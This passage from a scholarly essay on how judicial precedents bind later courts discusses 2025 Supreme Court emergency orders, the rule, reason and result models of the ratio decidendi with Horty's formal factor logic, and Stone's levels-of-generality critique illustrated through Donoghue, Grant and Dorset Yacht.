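The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Boyle*, on 23 July 2025, comes close to applying Goodhart's theory. Trump had dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission without giving the kind of cause that Congress required, and a district judge had ordered their reinstatement. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court had stayed similar orders about two other agencies, one of them the National Labor Relations Board. The Court held that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the application in *Boyle* because the safety commission exercised executive power in a similar way to the labour board, and the case did not otherwise differ from *Wilcox* "in any pertinent respect". It explained that interim orders do not settle the merits but do inform how a court should use its discretion in "like cases".

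Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that *Wilcox* had offered only one sentence hinting at the merits and two on the balance of harms. In her view, *Boyle* was a barely explained order resting on another, and the Court could cite both in the next case. She also noted that *Wilcox* had somehow made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

Both lower courts in *Boyle* distinguished *Wilcox*, on grounds that Vladeck, in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, considers entirely plausible. According to SCOTUSblog, the district judge had concluded that the safety commission closely resembled the agency in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a decision that upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss commissioners. The two precedents had opposite outcomes, and the commission had something in common with the agencies in both. Vladeck complains that lower courts must guess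 why the justices granted relief before they can tell which cases are alike. The courts in *Boyle* guessed wrong, and learned only afterward which resemblance counted.

Another district court had refused to follow *Wilcox* a few days earlier, in *Slaughter v. Trump*. Sauer (2025), the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, reported two of its reasons in a letter to the justices: the stay in *Wilcox* was not a decision on the merits, and it cited no substantive case law for its weighing of the harms. Goodhart's theory supports the first reason, because the outcome in *Wilcox* was only a temporary suspension, and a court could follow that outcome without deciding the merits the same way. The theory does not support the second, because for Goodhart a decision binds even when its reasons are poor or missing.

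The next dispute was about research grants. Earlier in 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Court had stayed an order requiring the government to pay education grants, because such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States. A district judge then found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had cancelled research grants under an arbitrary policy. The judge struck down both the policy directives and the cancellations, and considered the case "somewhat different" from *California*. The cancelled grants were worth $783 million, according to Vladeck's *174. Justice Gorsuch's Attack on Lower Courts*.

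In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Assn* (2025), decided on 21 August, the Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether the case was like *California*. Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues thought that the ruling against the directives distinguished the whole case from *California*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, found the grants "materially identical" and warned lower courts against defying the Court. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would also have granted the government's full request. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought that *California* covered the cancellations but not the directives, so the Court stayed only the part of the ruling on the cancellations.

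One fact in the NIH case complicates Lücke's repair. The researchers had said that they could not afford to continue without the grants. By Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's account, the appeals court treated this as a reason to refuse a stay, because these researchers, unlike the plaintiffs in *California*, would have to abandon trials and kill research animals. The Supreme Court treated it as a reason to grant one, because people without money could not repay the government if it eventually won. Both courts thought the fact was material, but they disagreed about which side it helped. Unless a court can settle that, it cannot tell whether the new case is stronger or weaker than the old one.

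Besides the similar facts, Gorsuch relied on the reasoning of *California*, which he found clear. He argued that a decision's reasoning, which he called its ratio decidendi, has authority in later cases even when the decision is only interim. Jackson replied that the reasoning in *California* amounted to half a paragraph, which the Court had produced in nine days without full written argument or a hearing. Gorsuch's argument helps little when an order gives no reasons. After the Court allowed layoffs at the Education Department in an unexplained order, an appeals court in Boston had to decide what the order meant for cuts at several smaller agencies. It concluded that the cases were not similar enough for the order to apply automatically, according to a news report republished by Portside.

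Legal scholars disagree about how much authority the orders should have. Bert Huang proposes that lower courts treat them as signals and decide how much weight to give each one, based partly on the kind of order and on whether the lower court expects to finish its own case first. McFadden and Kapoor (2026) reply that courts have regularly treated opinions from the emergency docket as precedents in recent years, and that Huang's approach would invite judges to flout them. That practice supports Goodhart in one respect, because it shows that a thinly explained decision can acquire authority. It doesn't show that judges can reliably work out what the decision requires, and in *Boyle* they could not.

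The argument continued in April 2026, when the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case about access to Social Security records by DOGE, the Trump administration's government efficiency unit. The Supreme Court had already stayed the injunction that denied DOGE access, and the appeals court threw the injunction out. The judges wrote 88 pages of opinions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appellate Judges Trade Barbs Over Supreme Court Emergency Docket* (2026) describes an open quarrel about how much weight the Supreme Court's emergency orders deserve, in which one judge accused a colleague of a "rhetorical assault" on the Court. The judges did not have to decide whether the facts of two cases were similar enough, because the Supreme Court had granted the stay in the same case.

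## The view that the court's stated reasons bind

The emergency orders of 2025 showed how hard it is to follow an unexplained decision. Most judgments include an explanation, and lawyers usually look for the ratio there. On this view they are right to, because a court binds later courts through the reasons it gives.

Stated reasons can settle how to describe a material fact, which Goodhart's method left open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's trust-property case, a trustee gave away trust property, and the recipient, who had paid nothing, had to return it. A lawyer who ignores the court's explanation could describe the missing payment in at least five ways: the recipient paid nothing, too little, less than a reasonable price, less than the beneficiary would have accepted, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. All five are true of a gift, but they lead to different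 results when a later recipient pays one pound, or half the market price. If the court said the property had to be returned because it was a gift, the later court knows which description to start from.

Stated reasons could also prevent a lot of litigation. If a court names the facts it relied on, and those facts were the real basis for its decision, one judgment can settle what would otherwise take a series of cases, each differing in one fact. In the same way, a demonstrator who explains an action might let a machine learn from one example what would otherwise take several.

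Theorists disagree about whether a court that gives its reasons lays down a rule or decides which considerations outweigh others.

### Precedents as rules

The legal theorists Joseph Raz, Neil MacCormick, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer have all defended versions of the rule model. In the trust case, the beneficiary (the person for whom the trustee held the property) relied on three facts: the recipient had received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the recipient had not paid. The recipient replied that the trustee had good title to the property and the legal power to transfer it, and that she had acted in good faith and did not know about the breach. The court ruled for the beneficiary because of the beneficiary's three facts. According to the rule model, the court created a rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it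 must give it back. Later courts apply this rule much as they would a statute.

On this model, the distinction between ratio and obiter is obvious, since the ratio is the rule and everything else is obiter. The model also explains why precedent makes the law more predictable. People can learn the rule and plan around it without guessing how a judge will weigh the details of their case.

Critics object that even when a court states its ratio, its exact words do not bind later courts. The Encyclopedia answers that lawyers also have to work out the law from the text of a statute, although they have more elaborate conventions for reading statutes. The law they draw from cases may be vaguer, but it can still consist of rules.

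### The puzzle of distinguishing

The practice of distinguishing is a more serious problem for the rule model. The second recipient, who used the property as security for a loan, met every condition of the rule, but the later court could still let her keep it. Simpson, who had argued that Goodhart could not find the material facts without a rule, called this a paradox. Rules are meant to make courts decide consistently, but these rules seem to change from case to case.

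Alexander holds the strictest version of this view. He thinks a court must apply the rule stated in a precedent to every case the rule covers, unless the court has the authority to overrule the precedent and chooses to use it. This makes the rule properly binding, but it also makes distinguishing illegitimate, although common lawyers learn that technique as students and courts at every level use it.

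Raz gave the more usual reply, which owes much to Simpson. He held that a court distinguishing a precedent may change its rule, but only if the new rule keeps the original conditions and still gives the original result in the first case. The second court could therefore rule that a recipient who did not pay must return property transferred in breach of trust unless she has relied on the gift to her disadvantage. This rule keeps the original conditions, and the first recipient still loses because she had not relied on the gift in that way. But the court could not drop the requirement of a breach of trust, because that would widen the rule. Nor could it confine the rule to recipients who acted in bad faith, because the first recipient acted in good faith and lost.

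These limits do constrain courts, but it is hard to see why they should be the right ones. If a later court can see how to improve a rule, it is unclear why it may only narrow it. The Encyclopedia adds that lawyers do not usually think of distinguishing as a change in the law. They treat the exception for people who have relied on a gift as something the law already contained, although no court had mentioned it. Raz's account also implies that a junior court can rewrite a senior court's rule, since even junior courts may distinguish.

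Raz and Schauer each suggested a way to make this power less peculiar. Raz suggested that a later court may add only those exceptions that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Aristotle had proposed much the same for legislation, saying that when a general law goes wrong in a particular case, the judge should say what the legislator would have said. Schauer suggested a presumption against distinguishing. The Encyclopedia's objection to both is that judges often introduce distinctions without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and don't generally act as if they needed a special excuse. This objection rests on lawyers' general experience rather than a count of cases, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the law contains these restrictions.

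Stephen Perry and Michael Moore proposed that the justification behind a precedent's rule binds later courts, rather than the rule itself. A court can then distinguish a precedent whenever the justification does not extend to the new facts. The loan case is a problem for this view because the justification does extend to its facts. The beneficiary still has a good claim to the property, and the recipient wins only because her reliance on the gift outweighs that claim. The proposal would also make arguments by analogy binding, since they too depend on the justification of an earlier decision, but in practice they are only persuasive.

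### Lamond's balance of reasons

Grant Lamond, a party to this dispute who also wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, argued in 2005 that a court decides which side has the better reasons on the facts before it, rather than making a rule, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. In his view, the ratio lists the facts that supplied the winning reasons. In the trust case, the court decided that a breach of trust and a failure to pay justified returning the property, and that nothing on the recipient's side defeated that justification.

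Such a reason holds only if other things are equal. They are not equal once the recipient has used the property as security for a loan, so the second court can weigh the reasons again without contradicting the first.

The second court may not, however, let the recipient keep the property because she acted in good faith. The first recipient had also acted in good faith, although the ratio did not mention it. If good faith were enough now, it should have been enough then, and only a court with the power to overrule can act on the belief that the precedent was wrong. Lamond's account therefore explains why judges describe so many facts that never appear in the ratio, since some of those facts are considerations that the winning reasons had to overcome.

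A judge who dislikes the precedent will still look for some other difference, perhaps that the first case was about land and this one is about jewellery. Lamond answers in the Encyclopedia that the judge must assume the precedent was right and then ask whether the difference makes the recipient's case stronger than it was on the original facts. If the type of property doesn't affect the merits, the judge must follow the precedent. Alexander has argued that such comparisons are not generally possible.

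Scholars also dispute how far Lamond's account departs from Raz's. McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that Lamond describes Raz's account inaccurately in important ways. Formal work on the two views also suggests that they are closer than they look.

### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty turned Lamond's idea into a formal theory. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) sought a logic of how decisions in particular cases constrain later courts but still leave them some freedom. He developed the theory with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in 2012. In his book *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) presents the theory at length and also applies it to exceptions to general rules and to words with unsettled boundaries.

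The theory describes cases in terms of factors, an approach that came from artificial intelligence. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the program HYPO, which compared legal cases by their factors, and its successor CATO, which arranged the factors in a hierarchy. Each factor favours one side, and a reason is a set of factors that favour the same side.

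The definitions below follow Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. A case has three parts:

$$c = \langle X, R, s \rangle$$

Here $X$ is the set of factors present, $s$ is the side that won, and $R$ is the reason the court gave. We can split $X$ into $X^s$, the factors that favoured the winner, and $X^{\bar{s}}$, the factors that favoured the loser. The court's reason must come from the winner's factors, so $R \subseteq X^s$.

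By deciding the case, the court creates a priority between reasons. Let $U$ be a reason for the loser and $V$ a reason for the winner. Then

$$U <_c V \quad \text{exactly when} \quad U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}} \ \text{and} \ R \subseteq V.$$

The court's reason outweighs every reason the loser could have built from the facts of the case. Any larger reason that contains the court's reason also outweighs them, because adding factors in a side's favour cannot weaken its argument.

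A body of precedents is inconsistent if one decision in it ranks $U$ below $V$ and another ranks $V$ below $U$. If the existing precedents are consistent, a court facing a new case may decide for either side, on any reason the facts support, as long as adding its decision keeps them consistent. If every possible decision for one side would make them inconsistent, the court is bound to decide for the other.

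To apply this to the trust case, let $T$ stand for the receipt of trust property, $B$ for the breach of trust and $N$ for the failure to pay. These factors favour the beneficiary. Let $O$ stand for the trustee's good title, $P$ for the power to transfer and $G$ for the recipient's good faith, all of which favour the recipient. The precedent is then

$$c_1 = \langle \{T, B, N, O, P, G\},\ \{T, B, N\},\ \text{beneficiary} \rangle.$$

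The court has ranked every combination of the recipient's three factors below $\{T, B, N\}$, including $\{G\}$ alone and the full set $\{O, P, G\}$.

Suppose a later case has the same six factors, and the judge wants to decide for the recipient because of her good faith. That decision would rank $\{T, B, N\}$ below $\{G\}$, the reverse of what the first court decided. Any other reason built from $O$, $P$ and $G$ would create the same conflict, so the judge has to decide for the beneficiary.

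A new case may add $L$, the recipient's reliance on the gift when she used it as security for a loan. The court may decide for her on the reason $\{L\}$, which would rank $\{T, B, N\}$ below $\{L\}$, a comparison no earlier court has made. It may instead decide for the beneficiary, which would extend the precedent to recipients who have relied on a gift. Either decision will bind later courts that face the same seven factors.

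This explains much of what is puzzling about distinguishing. When a junior court decides for the recipient because of the loan, it leaves all the priorities in the senior court's decision in force and only adds one, on a question the senior court did not face.

It also explains Raz's two limits. *The Logic of Precedent* and an earlier article by Horty, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), both show that courts that may narrow rules within Raz's limits have exactly the same freedom as courts that must keep their priorities consistent. The limits, which looked arbitrary as restrictions on rewriting a rule, are therefore what a court needs to respect earlier judgments about which reasons matter more. Horty prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, each adding a little as disputes arise.

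Applying the model requires a good deal of legal knowledge, because someone must first list the factors and decide which side each one favours. In the dispute over the NIH grants, two courts agreed that the researchers' lack of money was important but disagreed about which side it favoured, and the model's definitions provide no way to decide which court was right.

### The result model

The result model, which Horty also formalized, leaves out the court's stated reason. It asks only whether the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was. If $X$ is the old set of factors and $Y$ is the new one, the new case is at least as strong for side $s$ when

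$$X^s \subseteq Y^s \quad \text{and} \quad Y^{\bar{s}} \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}.$$

The precedent therefore binds only if the new case has every factor that helped the old winner and no new factor that helps the other side. In terms of priorities, the winner's whole set of factors prevailed, regardless of which ones the court mentioned. Mullins notes the connection with Goodhart, and the comparison of strength is also close to Lücke's repair of Goodhart's theory.

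In the trust case as it stands, the two models give the same answers. The court relied on all three factors that favoured the beneficiary, so its reason and the winner's whole set are identical. To separate the models, we need a fact that helped the beneficiary but that the court did not rely on. The Encyclopedia's example has no such fact, so suppose, as an invented addition, that the beneficiary was a child. Call this factor $C$. It gives the court some extra reason to protect the beneficiary, but the court still states its reason as $\{T, B, N\}$. The precedent becomes

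$$c_1' = \langle \{T, B, N, C, O, P, G\},\ \{T, B, N\},\ \text{beneficiary} \rangle.$$

In a later case, the beneficiary is an adult and everything else is the same, so $Y = \{T, B, N, O, P, G\}$.

Under the reason model, the later court is bound. To decide for the recipient, it would have to rely on some combination of $O$, $P$ and $G$ and rank it above $\{T, B, N\}$, but the first court ranked every such combination below $\{T, B, N\}$. The beneficiary's age is irrelevant because the first court did not make age part of its reason.

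Under the result model, the precedent does not bind the later court. The second condition holds because the recipient has no new factors on her side, but the first fails because $C$ was among the winner's factors in the precedent and is missing now. The first court decided that $\{T, B, N, C\}$ outweighed the recipient's case, which does not show that $\{T, B, N\}$ would have been enough alone.

The example now has eight factors, including the loan, which gives 256 possible combinations. The precedent settles 16 of them under the reason model and 8 under the result model. Each further fact that favoured the winner but that the court left out of its reason would double this ratio, so with three such facts in total, the reason model would settle eight times as many cases as the result model.

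Caution favors the result model, because the first court never had to decide a case about an adult and the parties had no reason to argue about one. Chief Justice Marshall's remark that courts seldom investigate how their principles bear on other cases applies here, even though the stated reason qualifies as part of the ratio. The argument for the reason model is that the court was asked why the beneficiary should win and chose an answer that did not depend on age. Under the result model, a court could never settle the law for adults in a case about a child, however clearly it explained itself.

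Under the result model, a court can also escape a precedent too easily. Zhang and colleagues, who test how well language models handle legal argument, define a distinction as either a factor that favored the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or a new factor favoring the other side. By that definition, a precedent binds under the result model exactly when there are no distinctions. But they also note that a lawyer can play down a distinction if another fact in the new case serves the same purpose. If the adult beneficiary were too ill to manage their own affairs, the illness might be as good a reason for protection as childhood. Someone who only compared the two lists of factors would see that $C$ was missing and conclude that the court was not bound.

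The reason model is harder to keep distinct from the result model when facts come in degrees. Suppose the first recipient paid nothing, and the court's reason was that she had paid less than half of what the property was worth. A later recipient has paid a tenth of its value. The court's reason covers her, but she paid at least a tenth, which the first recipient did not, and the later court can use this new factor to distinguish the precedent. Any recipient who paid more than the first one can make the same argument, so the precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong as the old one, as in the result model. Horty's *Modifying the reason model* (2020) acknowledges that the reason model had collapsed in this way and proposes a change to keep the two distinct. Facts that come in degrees, such as prices, distances and delays, are common in litigation.

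### Rigoni's extensions

In Horty's version, each case has a single reason, made up of facts present in the case. Adam Rigoni, who Mullins says helped extend the model, argued in 2015 that two common kinds of judgment do not fit this description.

In the first kind, the court gives several grounds, each sufficient on its own. Rigoni's example is a dispute over a yacht basin, in which the trial judge awarded the defendant attorney's fees on three grounds. These were a clause in the sale agreement that gave fees to the winning side, a contractual promise of indemnity, and a general principle of fairness. If we combined these into a single reason, an appeal court could defeat the whole award by rejecting any one of them, but the actual appeal court had to reject all three to overturn it. Rigoni therefore allowed a case to have several reasons, each of which outweighs everything on the losing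 side. Formally, it is as if three courts had decided the same dispute, each on a different ground.

This solves the problem that Wambaugh's test could not solve. Both rulings in the imagined version of *Mullen* are part of the ratio, because each was sufficient to outweigh the consumers' case. Lord Simonds had reached the same conclusion in *Jacobs* without a formal model.

The second kind of judgment sets out a general test for future cases. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered two state laws that gave public money to religious schools. It said such a law must have a secular purpose, must have a main effect that neither advances nor inhibits religion, and must not entangle the government excessively with religion. The Court found that both laws had a secular purpose but created too much entanglement, and it did not decide what their main effect was. In Horty's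 version of the model, the Court's reason was the entanglement, and the rest of the test was obiter. But courts treated the whole test as law for many years, until the Supreme Court abandoned it.

Rigoni's preferred solution was to let a court's reasons include hypothetical ones. The Court had said that failing any part of the test was enough to make a law unconstitutional. In the case itself, entanglement outweighed any defence the states could offer for their laws. Rigoni gave the same weight to the lack of a secular purpose and to a main effect on religion, although the Court had found neither in this case.

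A finding such as "excessive entanglement" is a conclusion drawn from simpler facts, in this case the states' supervision of the schools. Rigoni added a separate set of priorities for each such conclusion, so that a court's ruling on it can also bind later courts. For example, *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) allowed police officers to search a person for weapons if they reasonably believed that the person was armed and dangerous. In *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a bulge in a man's jacket justified that belief. If a later case involves a similar bulge and no new facts against that conclusion, the court must draw it again.

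These changes make the ratio much larger. It now includes the two parts of the *Lemon* test that did not affect the result, and the finding that the laws had a secular purpose, which favoured the side that lost. Under the necessity test all of this would be obiter, like the ruling on careless statements in *Hedley Byrne*.

Rigoni saw that moving more of the judgment into the ratio weakened one of the main arguments for a model based on stated reasons, which is that it preserves the distinction between ratio and obiter. If every factor on both sides counts, as in the result model, it is hard to see what in the judgment could be obiter. Rigoni also had no general answer to how detailed a binding ruling can be. Juries decide many of the more specific questions, such as whether a driver was careless, and a jury's verdict does not create a precedent.

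### Adding to the court's reason afterwards

The reason model protects the adult beneficiary only if later courts keep the first court's reason unchanged. A judge who wanted to decide for the recipient could say that the precedent, properly understood, was about a child's trust. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The later court replaces a clear ratio with a larger set of factors, all of which were present in the earlier case and favoured the winner.

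Courts have gotten around precedents by reading them narrowly. The doctrine of *Priestley v Fowler* protected employers when one worker injured another. Before Parliament abolished it, the House of Lords got around it by reading the earlier precedents as applying only to workers engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

Mullins proves that restrictive reinterpretation can neither make a consistent body of precedents inconsistent nor free a court from any outcome that the result model requires. But if there are no other limits, a court can keep adding factors until the ratio includes everything that favoured the winner. In the trust case, it need only add the child, which changes the reason from $\{T, B, N\}$ to $\{T, B, N, C\}$ and leaves the court free to decide against the adult. The reason model then collapses into the result model, and the court's stated reason has no force of its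 own. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn had described the extreme version of this practice, in which a court confines a precedent "to its particular facts".

One possible defence is to treat the absence of a factor as a factor for the other side. The judge would then be distinguishing the precedent in the ordinary way, because the beneficiary in the new case is an adult. Mullins thinks this sometimes works. If an airline has to let a passenger bring an assistance dog that is on a leash, the lack of a leash is a good reason to refuse another dog. But it does not always work. In a trade secrets dispute, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but a defendant gets no credit for not having bribed anyone. The trust case seems similar, because the beneficiary's being an adult does not strengthen the recipient's claim to keep the property.

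Horty rejects restrictive reinterpretation as a form of distinguishing because he thinks it implicitly overrules the precedent. Mullins also regards it as a limited form of overruling, and looks for further restrictions that would keep the two models distinct in practice. Cross and Harris accepted that later courts could reinterpret a precedent in this way, and Lamond calls it a second common way of distinguishing, though he adds that the name does not matter for most purposes. It does matter in the adult's case, because a junior court has no power to add the child's age to the first court's reason if doing so counts as overruling, but any court can add it if doing so counts as distinguishing. The first court's decision to leave the age out would then protect the adult only as long as later judges respect it.

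## The view that later decisions settle what an earlier one bound

Mullins counts it as a limited kind of overruling when a later court adds a fact to an earlier court's reason. That criticism assumes the earlier case already had a definite ratio. But on the fourth view, a single decision leaves open which of many rules it stands for, and later courts settle its ratio as they decide which new disputes it covers.

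Julius Stone made the best-known argument for this view in 1959, as part of his attack on Goodhart. In *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process*, Samek quotes Stone's distinction between the descriptive ratio, which is the reasoning that led a court to its decision, and the prescriptive ratio, which is the reasoning that later courts must follow. A judgment is good evidence of the descriptive ratio, but Stone thought it offered far too many candidates for the prescriptive one.

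### Levels of generality

The ginger beer in *Donoghue* was also a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Stone, adds that it was a consumable, an article for human use, and something that can injure people if made carelessly.

Montrose had already pointed out how much the choice of description matters for a single fact. Stone multiplied the problem. If a report contains nine facts, he wrote, there may be as many rival ratios as there are combinations of those facts, and lawyers can usually state each fact at several levels of generality as well. Suppose there are $n$ facts with $k$ possible descriptions each. A candidate rule either leaves a fact out or includes it under one of its descriptions, so the number of candidates is

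$$(k+1)^n.$$

| Facts in the report | One description each | Two descriptions each | Five descriptions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 216 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 46,656 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,683 | 10,077,696 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 60,466,176 |

The ten facts of *Donoghue* give the 1,024 sets we counted at the start if each fact has one description, and about sixty million if each has five, as the ginger beer does. Donoghue's victory fits every set, because all ten facts were present under all their descriptions.

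The figure is only a rough guide. Some facts don't have five sensible descriptions, and no lawyer would argue for most of the candidates. The count also assumes that the descriptions form a single scale from specific to general, which Samek denies. "Any dead snails" sounds narrower than "any noxious matter", but to someone whose concern is snails, a ban on snails is wider because it includes the harmless ones. How general a description is depends on the purpose of the person using it, so we can't fix Goodhart's method by telling lawyers to choose a description one level more general.

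Stone concluded that unless the new facts match the old ones in every respect, the later court has to decide whether the facts the two cases share matter more than the facts that are missing, and the earlier decision does not settle that question.

### From ginger beer to underwear

In June 1931, before the House of Lords decided Donoghue v Stevenson, an Adelaide doctor named Grant bought two pairs of woollen underpants and two singlets. He put on the first set on a Sunday, and by evening his ankles itched. He developed dermatitis that kept him in bed for seventeen weeks, and at times his doctor feared he would die. The trial judge found that the manufacturer had carelessly left sulphites in the wool, and awarded Grant £2,450 against both the shop and the manufacturer. Australia's High Court set the award aside, mainly over the evidence.

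In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* (1935), the Privy Council restored it. Grant had no contract with the manufacturer, so his claim against the manufacturer depended on *Donoghue*. Lord Wright, who gave the judgment, took the principle of *Donoghue* from Atkin's statement about manufacturers and their products rather than from Atkin's much wider remarks about neighbours.

The manufacturer's lawyer argued, without much conviction, that people swallow ginger beer but only wear underpants. Wright saw no logical difference, and pointed out that Atkin's examples had included soap and ointment. The lawyer then made a better argument, that Stevenson had sealed his bottle, whereas the underwear travelled in paper packets that the shopkeeper would open, so anyone might have tampered with it. Wright answered that *Donoghue* "did not depend on the bottle being stoppered and sealed", but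 on the article reaching its user with the defect it had when it left the factory.

*Grant* therefore removed two possible limits on *Donoghue*, that the product be a drink and that it be sealed. It also required the defect to be hidden and unknown to the consumer, which Atkin's formula had left mostly implicit, because a person who knowingly uses something noxious has chosen to run the risk.

The lawyer had also warned that if the courts extended *Donoghue* by "a hair's breadth", they could never draw a line. He imagined a foundry that casts a faulty rudder, which breaks years later and wrecks a liner. The Privy Council thought such a case might well be too remote. It said it was enough to decide the case in front of it, and left the exact limits for later.

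Grant's victory excludes any rule that requires ginger beer, a drink or a consumable. The remaining candidates describe the product as an article for human use or a thing that can injure, or leave it out altogether. These are three of the six options, so the number of candidates halves. If *Grant* halved the options for four of the ten facts, nearly four million candidates would remain. Varied training data excludes candidates for a machine in the same way, by changing the details while the right action stays the same.

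Justice James Edelman says in a speech published by the Supreme Court of Western Australia that the Privy Council expressed the ratio of *Donoghue* in *Grant*, a little more than three years after *Donoghue* was decided. Taken literally, that is the fourth view. But the court in *Grant* was unusually close to the one in *Donoghue*. Macmillan, one of the majority in *Donoghue*, sat on the *Grant* panel, and Edelman quotes a May 1932 letter to Atkin in which Wright called Atkin's judgment "magnificent and convincing". *Grant* is therefore weak evidence that later judges impose their own ideas on a precedent.

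### From underwear to yachts

A better test came from a case in which the defendant had not made anything. On the night of 21 September 1962, seven offenders from a Borstal, a custodial institution for young people, escaped from a training exercise on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. The three officers in charge of them had gone to bed. The offenders took a yacht, ran it into another, then boarded the second yacht and damaged it further. Its owners sued the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the officers.

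The House of Lords, in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), had to assume that all this was true and decide whether the officers could have owed the owners a duty of care. It held that they could. Lord Reid thought the time had come to say that Atkin's neighbour principle ought to apply unless there was some justification for excluding it. He named several exclusions, including many cases of purely economic loss and a passer-by's failure to help a stranger in distress. He also warned against reading Atkin's words as if they were a definition in a statute.

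This was a large change, because a claimant with a new kind of case had previously needed a precedent, whereas now the defendant needed a reason why the principle should not apply. The change relied on a passage that had not been part of the ratio under the milder version of Wambaugh's test.

Lord Diplock reached the same result but was far more suspicious of the neighbour principle, which he called "manifestly false" if taken as a universal rule. Atkin had drawn on the parable of the good Samaritan, and Diplock observed that the priest and the Levite, who left the injured man by the road, would have owed him nothing in English law. He also quoted Atkin's own warning in *Donoghue* that in this field "the actual decision alone should carry authority", though what the judges had said should be given due weight.

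Diplock then explained, with unusual candor for a judge, how he thought judges extend the law. A court collects the decisions that found a duty, lists the characteristics they share, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, and treats these as sufficient for a duty. In a new kind of case, at least one of them is missing, and the court has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether to drop that characteristic or redefine it "in more general terms" so that the new case fits. This description of judges' work makes the same point as Stone's argument about levels of generality.

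Diplock applied the method to two earlier cases in which prisoners had sued over assaults by fellow prisoners. He had been counsel for the Home Office in one of them and had conceded the duty himself. He extracted five characteristics from the two cases. The yacht case lacked two of these, because the boys were no longer in custody when they did the damage and the officers had no control over where the yacht was moored. The House had to decide whether either absence should matter.

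The American scholar Edward Levi had described a simpler version of this process, in which a judge sees that two cases are similar, announces the rule inherent in the earlier one, and applies it to the later one. Samek objected that the similarity can't be decisive unless a wider rule already makes it so. Diplock partly met this objection by admitting that the judge does not start from the cases alone. The analyst "must know what he is looking for", and so needs a general idea of who ought to owe a duty to whom before comparing decisions.

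Courts have since become more cautious about general formulas. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court rejected a single test for every duty of care. Lord Reed, quoted by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, complained that the Court of Appeal had mistaken "the whole point" of *Caparo*, an earlier decision from which lawyers had drawn a three-stage test. Under *Robinson*, courts should follow established precedent where it exists and otherwise reason by analogy. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, Leggatt and Burrows (2024) stressed the difference between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit, which is roughly the distinction Diplock had drawn in discussing the Levite.

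A lawyer explaining how far *Donoghue* reached would have had to give different answers in 1936, in 1971 and today, even though nobody has overruled the case or changed the wording of the judgments.

### Precedent as edict and precedent as example

Judges before the nineteenth century would have found this less puzzling. Leggatt begins his history with Sir Matthew Hale, a chief justice who died in 1676. Hale called the common law unwritten, even though many books recorded it, because its authority came from long use and not, like a statute's, from particular words. In his view, judicial decisions did not make law "properly so called", but they were weighty evidence of what the law was, especially when they agreed with earlier ones. He compared the common law to the ship of the Argonauts, which was still the same ship when it came home, although little of its original material remained.

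A century later, Lord Mansfield put more emphasis on principles. He thought English law would be "a strange science" if it rested on precedents alone. In 1774 he said that precedents "serve to illustrate principles, and to give them a fixed certainty". On this view, *Donoghue*, *Grant* and *Dorset Yacht* illustrate the same principle, and the ratio of *Donoghue* can't be identified from that case alone, much as a single point doesn't determine a line.

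This tradition developed before the strict doctrine of precedent, so it does not explain why a modern trial judge has to follow a Supreme Court decision that fits badly with the surrounding law.

Ronald Dworkin gave the principle view its best-known modern form. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he treated judging as interpretation, a search for the principles that both fit past decisions and best justify them. His view is close to Stone's in practice, since both expect the meaning of a case to depend on what comes after it. But Stone thought the later judge chooses between possibilities that the precedent left open, while Dworkin thought there was nearly always a right answer to find.

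Leggatt took the labels "edict" and "example" from his teacher Dworkin, who used them in conversation, though Leggatt could not find them in print. The view of precedent as edict is the purest form of the rule model, and it treats judges as minor legislators. A rule binds because a judge laid it down, whether or not it is a good rule, and what the rule is depends on what the judge intended. In a 1957 case about a circus elephant, Devlin J went so far as to say that only the judge who makes a remark can decide whether it is ratio or dictum.

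Someone who sees a precedent as an example gives authority to what the court did on the facts before it. Later courts then have to work out what that decision was an example of.

Leggatt traces the edict view to Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who insisted that judges make the common law and thought this a defect in it. Bentham called it "dog law" because a man trains his dog by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. Judges who legislate likewise always do so after the event. Leggatt thinks the edict view has no answer to this objection, and prefers to say that judges interpret existing law. The distinction might not have mattered to Stevenson, who bottled his ginger beer in 1928 and learned in 1932 what duty he had owed.

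Leggatt's other objection, which is stronger and which other critics of the rule model share, is that a court's exact words do not bind later courts. Lawyers still argue about whether the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* applies only to abnormal uses of land, and they are not arguing about what a sentence means. Leggatt notes that barristers nevertheless increasingly treat snippets of judgments as if Parliament had passed them. Reid, who had refused to read Atkin that way, disliked having a single judgment in an important appeal because lawyers tend to read it like a statute.

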